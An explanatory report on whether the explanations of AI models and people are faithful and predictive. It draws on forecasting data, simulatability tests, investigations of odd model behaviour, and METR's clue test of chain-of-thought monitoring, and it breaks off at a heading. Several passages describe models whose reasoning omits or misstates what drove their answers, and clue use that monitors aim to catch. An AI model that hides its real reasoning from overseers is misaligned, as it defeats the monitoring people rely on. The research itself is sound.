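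Finally, it matters whether people apply their stated reasons to new cases before or after someone has challenged those reasons. Summers's vegetarian adopts an ethical principle and gradually learns to live by it, and the principle's merits don't depend on how it was first adopted. But consistency can just as easily preserve a bad conclusion. In a sequel to the newspaper story, Dana sees Julio keep extra change from a café worker. She remembers deciding that this was fine in her own case, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that it is fine for him too. She has nothing to gain this time and reports her reasoning faithfully, but her explanation is only as good as the rationalization it rests on. A listener who finds no bias in her judgment of Julio would still need to ask how she came to believe that keeping the newspaper seller's money was acceptable.

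## Judging the agent's competence from its explanation

An experienced radiologist may recognise a fracture at a glance and, when a student later asks how, point to a break in the bone's outline and some swelling beside it. If she used neither sign, her explanation is unfaithful, but someone who knew no radiology could hardly have given it. The student can look up whether these are signs of a fracture, even if he can't yet see them on the film. If they are, he has some reason to trust her diagnosis.

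Good reasons support the agent's answer indirectly. They are evidence that the agent knows the subject, and agents that know the subject are right more often. This holds even if the reasons didn't cause the decision, provided that good reasons are harder to produce without that knowledge.

### Why good reasons can be a sign of competence

Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. The usual example is a university degree. If studying is harder for less able people, fewer of them will finish, so an employer can treat a degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful for the job.

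An explanation signals competence only if able agents can produce it more easily than less able ones. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that writing a rationale takes time and effort, so forecasters in their model write none unless the person collecting the forecasts commits to ignoring forecasts without one. That rule would produce more explanations, but if writing one takes everyone the same effort, only the quality of an explanation can show who knows the subject.

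Suppose half of a group of agents are competent. Competent agents answer correctly 80% of the time and give sound reasons 90% of the time. The others answer correctly 50% of the time and give sound reasons 30% of the time. Before reading an agent's reasons, a reader should expect its answer to be right with probability 0.65. Competent agents are three times as likely to give sound reasons, so reading them raises the probability that the agent is competent from 0.5 to 0.75. The probability that its answer is right is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725.

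Now suppose the less competent agents learn to write sound reasons 85% of the time without learning anything else about the subject.

| How often the other agents give sound reasons | What the reader finds | Probability that the agent is competent | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Sound reasons | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| 30% | Unsound reasons | 0.125 | 0.54 |
| 85% | Sound reasons | 0.51 | 0.654 |
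| 85% | Unsound reasons | 0.40 | 0.62 |

Once nearly every agent can write sound reasons, they are almost no evidence of competence, raising its probability by little more than one percentage point. Unsound reasons are still somewhat informative, because they lower that probability by 10 points.

The calculation assumes that an agent's reasons depend on its competence but not on whether this answer is right. That fits an agent that answers by intuition and then defends whatever it said. Even if the reader became certain that such an agent was competent, expected accuracy would rise only to 0.8. If wrong answers are also harder to defend, sound reasons are stronger evidence of a right answer than the table shows.

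Readers can learn more about an agent's competence from several explanations than from one. In the original example, if an agent gives sound reasons on three separate questions, the odds that it is competent are 27 to 1. But if incompetent agents give sound reasons 85% of the time, a reader would need 20 sound explanations in a row to be 75% confident that the agent is competent.

### Evidence from human forecasters

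Forecasting tournaments are a good test of this inference because people explain predictions that later turn out right or wrong. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. It used only the first explanation each forecaster gave on a question, and only if it had at least ten words. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics or oversimplifying. A statistical model then combined the scores into a single measure of quality.

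The correlation between explanation quality and forecast accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters who had explained at least ten forecasts in a season. Accuracy was measured relative to the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts on the same question. The correlation is lower for single forecasts partly because of luck. Someone who sensibly gives an event a 10% chance will look badly wrong one time in ten, and averaging over many questions removes much of this noise.

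Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by explanation quality. Accuracy improved sharply from the lowest group to the third, then changed little. As in the table, bad explanations were more informative than good ones, so explanation quality was more useful for identifying weak forecasts than for picking out the best.

An explanation doesn't replace a track record. Forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the quality of their explanations. For a single forecast, though, the explanation was a slightly better guide than the forecaster's past accuracy, with a correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.13.

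Some of this information may not come from the reasons. GPT-4o saw the forecast as well as the explanation, and one of the most heavily weighted patterns was whether the two agreed. Its training data might also have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. Karvetski and colleagues addressed the second problem by applying the same scoring to 42,809 forecasts on questions that resolved in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The correlations were similar, at 0.16 for forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters.

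Nobody tested whether the explanations were faithful, and Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that some may be post-hoc. The correlations suggest that a reader can learn about a forecaster's skill from an explanation without knowing whether it is faithful.

### Evidence from language models

Settling on an answer before explaining it isn't in itself a sign that a language model is wrong. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026) examines a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. On two sets of reasoning questions, both right and wrong answers stabilised, on average, with more than 95% of the explanation still unwritten. On one set, right answers stabilised slightly earlier. A reader therefore has to look for signs of error in the content of the explanation.

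Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, used explanations to judge the competence of four models released in 2025: GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models read transcripts of mathematics lessons, labelled what the teacher was doing, such as restating a student's words, and briefly justified each label. Labels that trained educators had already given the same transcripts served as the right answers. Ahtisham and colleagues didn't assume that the justifications were faithful.

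They then trained simple classifiers to predict whether a label was right using only the words of its justification. They used about 80% of the 30,300 justifications for training and tested the classifiers on the rest. The best classifier was correct 81% of the time. Its published error rates imply that always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct about 54% of the time.

Part of this success may come from inferring which label the model chose, since some labels are easier to get right than others. For example, the word "verbatim" in a justification shows that the model chose "restating". All five classifiers read the justifications, so comparing them doesn't show how well a classifier would do with the label alone. Ahtisham and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each label, which removes this advantage. On a measure where 1 is perfect, these scored 0.86 for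 "pressing for accuracy" but only 0.48 for "pressing for reasoning". The scores partly depend on how often each label was right, but they suggest that even within one task, justifications are much more useful for some labels than for others.

### How fluency weakens the link

Length seems to have impressed readers of the forecasters' explanations, much as detail impressed Graeber and colleagues' listeners. In the last season of the forecasting tournament, other forecasters rated how useful 5,190 of the explanations were. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the explanation's length, but length had almost no correlation with accuracy. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o's scores, although the comparison is a little unfair to the raters, who didn't see the forecasts. In the 2025 data, people's ratings predicted the accuracy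 of single forecasts slightly better than the automatic scores did, but length still strongly influenced the ratings.

Ahtisham and colleagues found that language models usually gave longer justifications for wrong labels. Wrong justifications were as complex as right ones, with about as many words of contrast such as "but" and "however". Errors were easiest to detect in GPT-5 and o3, and harder in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations will look more like right ones as models become more fluent. That would resemble the move from 30% to 85% in the worked example, though four models are too few to establish a trend.

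### Facts and intermediate results

Specific facts remain useful because they are harder to invent convincingly, and a reader can often check them. Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasts explained with concrete facts tended to be more accurate than those explained with vague generalities. The raters recognised this but gave facts too much weight. They also barely penalised extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of a poor forecast when all the patterns were considered together.

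In the classroom transcripts, a typical justification for a correct label said that the teacher had repeated the student's answer, "No", verbatim, which anyone can check against the transcript. A typical justification for a wrong label said only that the teacher had asked a question to make sure all the students were following, which could describe much of any lesson.

Correct details in an explanation don't guarantee a correct decision. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tests models that judge images and counts an explanation as valid if it fits both the image and the model's decision. The models sometimes gave valid explanations for wrong decisions, and how strongly validity was linked to correctness varied between models.

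When a problem takes several steps, a reader can also check the intermediate results. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) breaks models' reasoning into separate claims and traces which of them support the solution. In solved problems, the claims were more often correct when more of the reasoning supported the solution (a correlation of 0.58). On one kind of puzzle, the first error came earlier in failed attempts than in successful ones. A reader who finds a mistake in the opening steps therefore has some reason to doubt the rest before checking it.

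### Admitted doubt

Hedges such as "might" and "possibly" are a weak sign of error in short answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 2.2. The absence of a hedge multiplies them by about 0.85, so an unhedged answer is barely more trustworthy than average. The models also rarely admitted to guessing when a question lacked necessary context. They noted the gap or stated an assumption first in only 27 of 471 answers to such questions.

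The absence of hedging means more in long reasoning, where some hedging is normal. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) reports that seven models reasoned without hedging on about a quarter of questions, and 96.1% of those answers were right. However, models may hedge less on easy questions simply because they write less. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests this for one small model on mathematics problems. The number of hedges predicted correctness well, but did no better than chance after controlling for length.

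*Pinocchio* (2026) describes a model trained to estimate whether a response is correct from its text. Adding or deleting hedges barely changed the model's performance, and length alone was a much worse predictor, so the model must have used other features of the text. The table gives each method's AUC for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The questions and models differ between rows, so small gaps in AUC mean little.

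| What the method uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hedging in short answers | 0.56 |
| Number of hedges in one model's mathematical reasoning | 0.81 |
| The same, after removing the effect of length | 0.47 |
| Length of the response, in the *Pinocchio* tests | 0.57 |
| Full text of the response, read by the trained model | 0.86 |
| The same, comparing only responses to the same question | 0.73 |

The last two rows differ because the trained model can score well partly by recognising hard questions, which a reader could do without any explanation. The 0.73 figure is the better measure of what the response itself reveals.

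Someone who counts words like "might" can also mistake the subject of an explanation for the agent's own doubt. In an example from Ahtisham and colleagues, the justification for a wrong label includes the remark that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. The phrase describes an idea from the lesson, but they take it as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

Training can make the wording more informative. *CoRA* (2026) describes a method that aligns a model's confidence with its reasoning. For one model, surface wording predicted whether a mathematical answer was correct with an AUC of 0.59 before this training and 0.74 after it. Many of the AUCs in medicine and science stayed between 0.50 and 0.60, perhaps because a model that has learned a false medical fact can state it in the same words as a true one.

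### Advisers who want to look expert

This report has so far ignored the agent's wish to appear competent, but many advisers depend on their reputation. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an adviser who receives private evidence about some fact and reports it to an evaluator. The adviser can't prove what the evidence was and, in the basic model, doesn't know how good their evidence tends to be. The evaluator later learns the truth and uses it to judge the adviser's ability.

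An adviser in this position looks able by being right, so when one answer is already very likely, an adviser whose evidence points the other way will often look better by ignoring that evidence. In the simplest version, with two possible answers, advisers can report honestly only if the prior probability of each answer lies between 1 − a and a, where a is the advisers' average accuracy. In the worked example, a is 0.65, so the range is 0.35 to 0.65.

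Suppose such an adviser is assessing a monitor that has a 70% chance of being good, and the adviser's evidence suggests that it is bad. That evidence lowers the chance only to 56%. An evaluator who expects honesty will put the adviser's probability of competence at 0.62 after a correct report and 0.29 after a wrong one. Reporting "good" therefore gives the adviser an expected reputation of 0.47, while reporting "bad" gives 0.43. The adviser says "good", just as an adviser with favourable evidence would, so the evaluator learns nothing from the report about the monitor, or about the adviser's ability even if the monitor turns out to be good.

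The third clinic's manager would face the same temptation if she cared about her reputation for running good trials. The trials are right 70% of the time, so honest reports are possible only if the prior probability is between 0.30 and 0.70, but after two purchases the prior is 0.845. If managers differ in skill and don't know how skilled they are, each would claim a positive trial whatever the result, so the fabrication rate would be 1.

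Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that advisers whose evidence can vary in strength almost never have an incentive to report it exactly. In their main examples, advisers shade their reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme report looks like the product of poor evidence. In *Professional Advice* (1999), they find that such an adviser can at best credibly convey which way the evidence points, not how strongly. Competition doesn't help in their later model if the advisers' evidence is independent and they care about their expected standing relative to others.

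Advisers who know their own ability may be tempted to exaggerate instead, because able advisers hold extreme views more often and an evaluator who takes stated views at face value will be impressed by an extreme one. In the version with two possible answers, if the prior favors one strongly enough, an able adviser always reports evidence against it, while a less able adviser sometimes hides that evidence.

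*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment based on this theory, found that people often misreported their evidence even when honesty could have been a stable strategy. Readers can't assume advisers are honest just because the theory permits it.

The model concerns reports, but it also applies to stated reasons when they describe private evidence. Conventional reasons for the expected answer reveal least about competence, because able and less able advisers both have a motive to give them. An evaluator who later learns the truth limits how far an adviser can slant reasons toward the expected answer, but a reader who never learns the outcome lacks this protection. When readers rate an adviser on the text alone, as in the forecasting tournament, the adviser could gain more by writing at greater length.

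The result also depends on the adviser being unable to prove what the evidence was. If the third manager attached her trial's raw readings and the reference measurements, a reader could see whether the monitor passed and whether she knew how to test it. She could still invent the readings, but that would be harder than writing that the trial went well, especially if she didn't know what plausible readings look like.

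## Predicting the agent's other decisions

A company that hopes to sell the third clinic's manager a thermometer would find a forecast of what she will do if her next trial goes badly more useful than her raw readings. Her report attributes her purchase to a successful trial, so it seems to provide that forecast. A tester can check whether the report helps by using the comparison that Mayne and colleagues used. A predictor, either a person or a language model, sees the agent's decision and forecasts what the agent will do in a related case, first without the explanation and then with it. The tester compares both forecasts with what the agent does.

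After many such cases, the tester compares the predictor's accuracy with the explanation (A_with) and without it (A_without). The difference is the simulatability gain:

gain = A_with − A_without

Mayne and colleagues also divide it by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the normalized simulatability gain:

normalized gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

For GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, predictors were right about 72.5% of decisions without its explanations and 82.05% with them, a gain of 9.55 percentage points. Without the explanations they were wrong 27.5% of the time, so the explanations removed 9.55/27.5, or about 35%, of their errors. This fraction is the normalized gain. It would be 1 if the explanations made every prediction right, and it is negative when predictors do worse with them.

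The normalized form makes it fairer to compare agents that are not equally easy to predict, but it is unstable when predictors already do well. If they are right 98% of the time, one extra percentage point counts as a normalized gain of 50%.

### How the choice of related cases can spoil the test

The third clinic's manager copies her neighbours if two of them have bought something, and follows her own trial if none of them has. Suppose a predictor knows only that she bought the monitor and expects her to buy again whatever happens. After reading her report, the predictor expects her to do whatever her trial suggests.

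| Have two neighbours bought the thermometer? | Her trial | What she does | Is the predictor right without the report? | Is the predictor right with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | Buys | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Fail | Buys | Yes | No |
| No | Pass | Buys | Yes | Yes |
| No | Fail | Declines | No | Yes |

If the tester uses the four cases equally often, the predictor is right 75% of the time with or without the report, so the gain is zero. If the tester uses only products the neighbours have already bought, the report cuts accuracy from 100% to 50%. If the tester uses only products no neighbour has tried, the report raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a normalized gain of 1. The unfaithful report gets a perfect score in that last test because it describes a habit she has but did not use when she bought the monitor.

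Mayne and colleagues discuss three other ways of choosing cases badly. If a tester changes one feature at a time, the test misses decisions that depend on a combination of features. If a tester changes features independently, the cases may make no sense. One earlier method, applied to medical records, produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. If the new case is too different from the original, the predictor needs facts that the explanation could not be expected to contain. For example, a model may justify its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving both weights. To predict whether it will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight.

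They solved this by using public datasets to find pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. In a separate test on one model, the normalized gain fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ.

Two studies by the same researchers show how much the results depend on such choices. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, and created follow-up questions in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some" or swapping a key word for a near synonym. Explanations written after the answer raised a weak predictor's accuracy by about 32 percentage points, and chains of thought raised it by 30. A stronger predictor gained only about 15 points from either kind, since it could already predict more of the answers without them. Explanations also improved the predictions of human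 participants, who saw 50 of the questions with their follow-ups.

Later in the year, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passage. This time, chains of thought raised prediction accuracy by 18 to 24 points across three models, but explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4.5. One likely reason is that a chain of thought about one question often mentions parts of the passage that are relevant to the other. When they used one model's chain of thought to predict a different model's answers, most of the gain remained. For Llama 3, the gain fell from 24 points to an average of 18. Much of what the predictor learned was therefore about the passage rather than the model.

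Mayne and colleagues found the opposite in the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user helped predictors more than their chains of thought did. The chains of thought were more than five times as long, which may have made the important factors harder to find. No single kind of explanation is best for prediction in general.

### Ordinary decisions with known factors

Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, using 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. In six of them, the models had to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, whether an employee would leave, whether a person earned over $50,000, and whether a bank customer would open a deposit account. In the seventh, they had to choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The 18 models came from five families, and five language models acted as predictors.

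Explanations helped predictors for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. These are the results for six of the models, including those with the lowest and highest normalized gains:

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 8.1 | 29.2% |
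| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |

The smallest models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not have consistently more useful explanations. Longer reasoning made little difference.

An explanation can help predict a model's other decisions even when the model's answers are often wrong. On the six datasets with right answers, Gemma 3 27B was right only about half the time, yet its explanations had a normalized gain of 35%. Explanations also helped predictors more when the model had stated high confidence (a gain of 11.9 points) than when it had stated low confidence (4.5 points). But the high-confidence answers were right less often, 57% of the time compared with 68% for the much rarer low-confidence answers.

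The predictors tended to overestimate how often a small change in a case would change a model's answer, and some of the gain came from correcting this mistake. When the answer had stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly forecast a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% with one. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. The size of the gain therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation.

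Results also varied between subjects. The average normalized gain was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the self-driving car. On the car questions, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made predictions worse, and the normalized gain for one of them was −30%.

No explanation could bring the predictors to a normalized gain of 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently each time. Mayne and colleagues estimated that always predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would yield a gain of only 78%. Predictors given its explanations reached 36%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

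### When every predictor is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and between 6% and 9% for the most capable models.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose what a car with failed brakes should do. Going straight would kill four men in the car, and swerving would kill four women who were crossing on a red light. The men and women had the same occupations. The model chose to go straight and explained that actively swerving would endanger people who were not in the car's path. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

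A reader who believed either explanation would have expected the car to go straight again. In both versions the women survived, so sex probably influenced the choice, although Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer to each question and a single reversal can happen by chance. The explanation does not help predict the second decision, but a reader can still assess its argument against swerving on its merits, like any other argument of unknown origin.

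The label "highly misleading" is a little too strong for the whole category. An explanation falls into the category if every predictor was wrong with it, even if none of them would have been right without it. In some of these cases, the model's answer must have been hard to foresee, and the explanation failed to help.

### Why predictive value is not the same as faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues present the normalized gain as a measure of faithfulness, with a score of 1 meaning perfect faithfulness. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. There is a good argument for this. If age really decided a diagnosis, an explanation citing age should help a reader predict the diagnosis of an older patient. The measure also works without a planted cue, which matters because newer models increasingly ignore such cues.

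Faithful explanations usually help with prediction, but an explanation that helps may still be unfaithful, as the manager's report was in the cases where no neighbour had bought. A faithful explanation can also have a normalized gain of zero if the predictor had already guessed the reason. In this report's terms, the normalized gain measures how informative an explanation is about the agent's other decisions.

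Mayne and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, they replaced each model's explanation with one by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The predictor still had to predict what the original model would do. They used the three best models from each family.

| Model family | Normalized gain with the model's own explanation | Normalized gain with another model's explanation |
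|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. However, about nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the original model's reasoning. An outside explanation can describe the original model's process only by coincidence or because the two models think alike. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from knowledge about how such cases usually go, which the explainer stated and the predictor had not worked out alone.

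The remaining points are better evidence of self-knowledge. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she was new to the company, and Sonnet stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. The researchers then edited her record to show a higher degree and a few more years at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five predictors predicted both responses when they had the correct model's explanation, and all five were wrong when the explanations were swapped.

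Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to their own workings, but a reading that assumes less is also possible. A model that gives weight to length of service will tend to do so both when it answers and when it explains, even if it writes the explanation without drawing on whatever produced the answer. The explanation would then reveal the lasting tendency that someone needs to know to predict the model's next decision, without reporting how it made this one.

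### Unusual behaviour with unknown causes

The records in six of those datasets have 8 to 13 features, so a reader knows in advance what might have influenced the answer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviour whose possible causes nobody had listed in advance. Its method, CHIVE, starts with a model's responses to thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. A second model, the investigator, picks out behaviour that seems strange. It then edits the prompt to remove or change a suspected cause, collects new responses and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate check assesses whether the experiments support the investigator's conclusion.

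In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had misled the model, since the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

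Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test whether a predictor can foresee the effect of an edit. The predictor read the model's response and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal activity:

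- an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about that activity;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activity at a chosen word in ordinary sentences;
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into labelled features.

The table gives the AUC for each predictor on claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Predictor | Response only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
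|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any predictor, and two made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse at predicting. The results were similar on a second model and with different settings. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Among 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the link in only three. For example, a tool can show that a model is representing a famous television show without showing that the model chose it because of its place in a list.

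That example comes from a test of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning on. A user asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought credited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the chain of thought would have expected the move to make no difference.

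In another case, the chain of thought gave no false reason but was still no help. A user wanted a timeline of an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. In 29 of 30 responses, the model described the real, peace-seeking Wilson. Its reasoning planned the geopolitics at length, but in 27 of the 30 it didn't discuss how to portray Wilson. When the investigator gave the president a fictional name, only 3 of 30 responses made him peace-seeking. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, and most of the chains of thought gave no sign of this.

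Karvonen and colleagues also asked models to explain their strange behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictors. Explanations from untrained models did not help. The researchers then trained two models on the results of earlier investigations, including what had caused each behaviour. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

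### Why the two studies are compatible

These results seem to contradict those of Mayne and colleagues because the two teams studied different decisions. Whether an employee will leave usually depends on familiar factors such as pay and length of service, so an explanation that names one of them helps the predictor pick the right factor from a short list. The CHIVE investigator, by contrast, keeps only surprising behaviour. This removes most decisions with an obvious reason and leaves a disproportionate share of behaviour that people and models explain badly.

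The predictors also started with different information. In the CHIVE tests, the predictor had the full response and a claim that included a suspected cause, so an explanation could help only by showing whether that cause was the right one. In the tests on ordinary records, predictors without an explanation saw only the answer and had to work out which features influenced the model's decisions.

Finally, the finding that tools gave no gain concerns reading internal activity, which Mayne and colleagues did not test. The finding comparable to theirs is that untrained models' explanations did not help predict unusual behaviour. This fits the differences within their own data, where strong predictors gained less and explanations of the self-driving car's choices sometimes made predictions worse.

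The evidence on self-knowledge is harder to reconcile. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models on the same data about how one of them behaved, then tested which could better predict that model's responses to edits. They repeated the test with the models' roles swapped, and neither model predicted itself better than the other could. A model's advantage in explaining itself may be too small to appear in this kind of test, or may exist only for routine decisions. The researchers also suggest that any advantage may appear only with more training data on such varied behaviour.

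### How people compare

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) raised the same question about people and described the kind of shopper Barez and colleagues mention. Passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

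In another experiment they reported, participants read a job applicant's file and rated her. The researchers varied facts in the file, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants then said how much each fact had influenced their ratings, and outsiders who had not read the file guessed how such facts would influence someone. The two sets of answers were very similar, and for most ratings neither matched the real effects. Both were accurate about the ratings of her intelligence, where common sense about academic records happened to be right.

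Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying a shared theory about what influences people, not by observing what influenced them. Such an explanation is plausible, but a reader who already holds the theory learns nothing new from it, so its simulatability gain for that reader would be about zero, even where the theory is correct. In the tests described above, other models' explanations helped predictors nearly as much as the original model's own. The explanations may have helped there because the predictors had not applied the shared theory for themselves.

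Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, replied that the experiments were unfair to the participants. Each person read only one version of the file, so they couldn't see how another version would have changed their rating. The researchers measured the real effects by comparing groups, and an average difference between groups may not describe what happened in any one person. A participant who says the coffee didn't influence her could be right even if it influenced the group on average.

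Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what they report and when. People can accurately say what they are thinking while they solve a problem, because they are attending to it at that moment. They are less reliable when asked later why they did something, since they may never have attended to the reason. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know things about their own history, attention and intentions that outsiders don't. A manager who remembers a bad experience with a supplier may therefore explain her choice better than any outsider could.

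Giving reasons can also change what people say they prefer. Wilson, Dunn and colleagues (1984), in *Effects of Analyzing Reasons on Attitude–Behavior Consistency*, asked some participants to list the reasons for their attitudes before stating them. In one study, participants rated a set of puzzles and later had free time to play with them. In another, people who were dating rated their relationships, and the researchers checked months later whether the couples were still together. The ratings predicted later behaviour less well among those who had listed reasons. Wilson argues that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, adopt the attitude those reasons suggest, and later go back to acting on feelings that the reasons left out.

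The effect depends on what drives the later behaviour. Millar and Tesser (1986), in *Effects of Affective and Cognitive Focus on the Attitude–Behavior Relation*, also used puzzles. When participants expected a test of the skills the puzzles trained, their ratings predicted their behaviour better if they had thought about their reasons. When they were playing for enjoyment, their ratings predicted it better if they had thought about their feelings.

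If the clinic manager has to defend her next purchase to a board, the reasons she gives now may be a fair guide to what she will buy, because she will need reasons for that purchase too. If nobody will ask her to defend it, the thermometer company would learn more from what she bought the earlier times her own trial failed.

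## Detecting an influence the explanation does not mention

The thermometer company needs to know that the manager copies her neighbours, but her report never mentions them. A reader can sometimes detect an influence that an explanation omits or even denies, because the stated reasons don't account for the decision but the influence would.

Suppose a student who has struggled all year hands in the right answer to a very hard maths problem, with two lines of working that don't lead to it. He doesn't mention copying, but his teacher will suspect it. If 60% of students who copied the answer would write working like this, compared with only 3% of those who solved the problem, the likelihood ratio for copying is 20. The working is strong evidence that he copied the answer, even though it doesn't help anyone see why the answer is right.

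An explanation may also include a number with no source, or a step that serves only to reach a suggested answer. One example is the cosine of 0.8 in a derivation that a model worked backwards from a hint. To notice such things, the reader has to know roughly what a genuine solution would look like.

### METR's test with problems too hard to solve

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested how well a reader can use these signs. METR adapted a cue test by Anthropic in which the cue is a clue to a question that the model can't answer. Using the clue stands in for harmful reasoning that a developer would want to catch.

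Anthropic's questions were multiple choice, so a model could get one right by luck. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 such questions without any clue, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. So if a model switches to the right answer when given a clue, its explanation may omit the clue because the clue did not affect the answer.

METR assembled 199 hard maths problems with whole-number answers and tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B on them. For each model, METR kept only the problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then got one right when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

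METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In the easiest, a Stanford professor states the answer. In another, a software record gives the expected answer as the length of a certain sentence plus 4,002. A third is an email exchange about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8 inches. One email mentions that adding 4 to the puzzle's solution, 11, gives the target answer, 15.

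METR measured how difficult each clue was for each model by asking the model 100 times to work out the answer without writing any reasoning. It classified the clue as trivial if the model succeeded at least 99% of the time, and as requiring written reasoning if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. It dropped clues that the model couldn't reliably solve even with reasoning.

The models usually ignored the clues and worked on the maths problem. METR therefore used a prompt that labelled the maths problem unsolvable and the clue solvable, and calculated its overall results only from clues that a model used at least 95% of the time.

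### Strict and relaxed faithfulness

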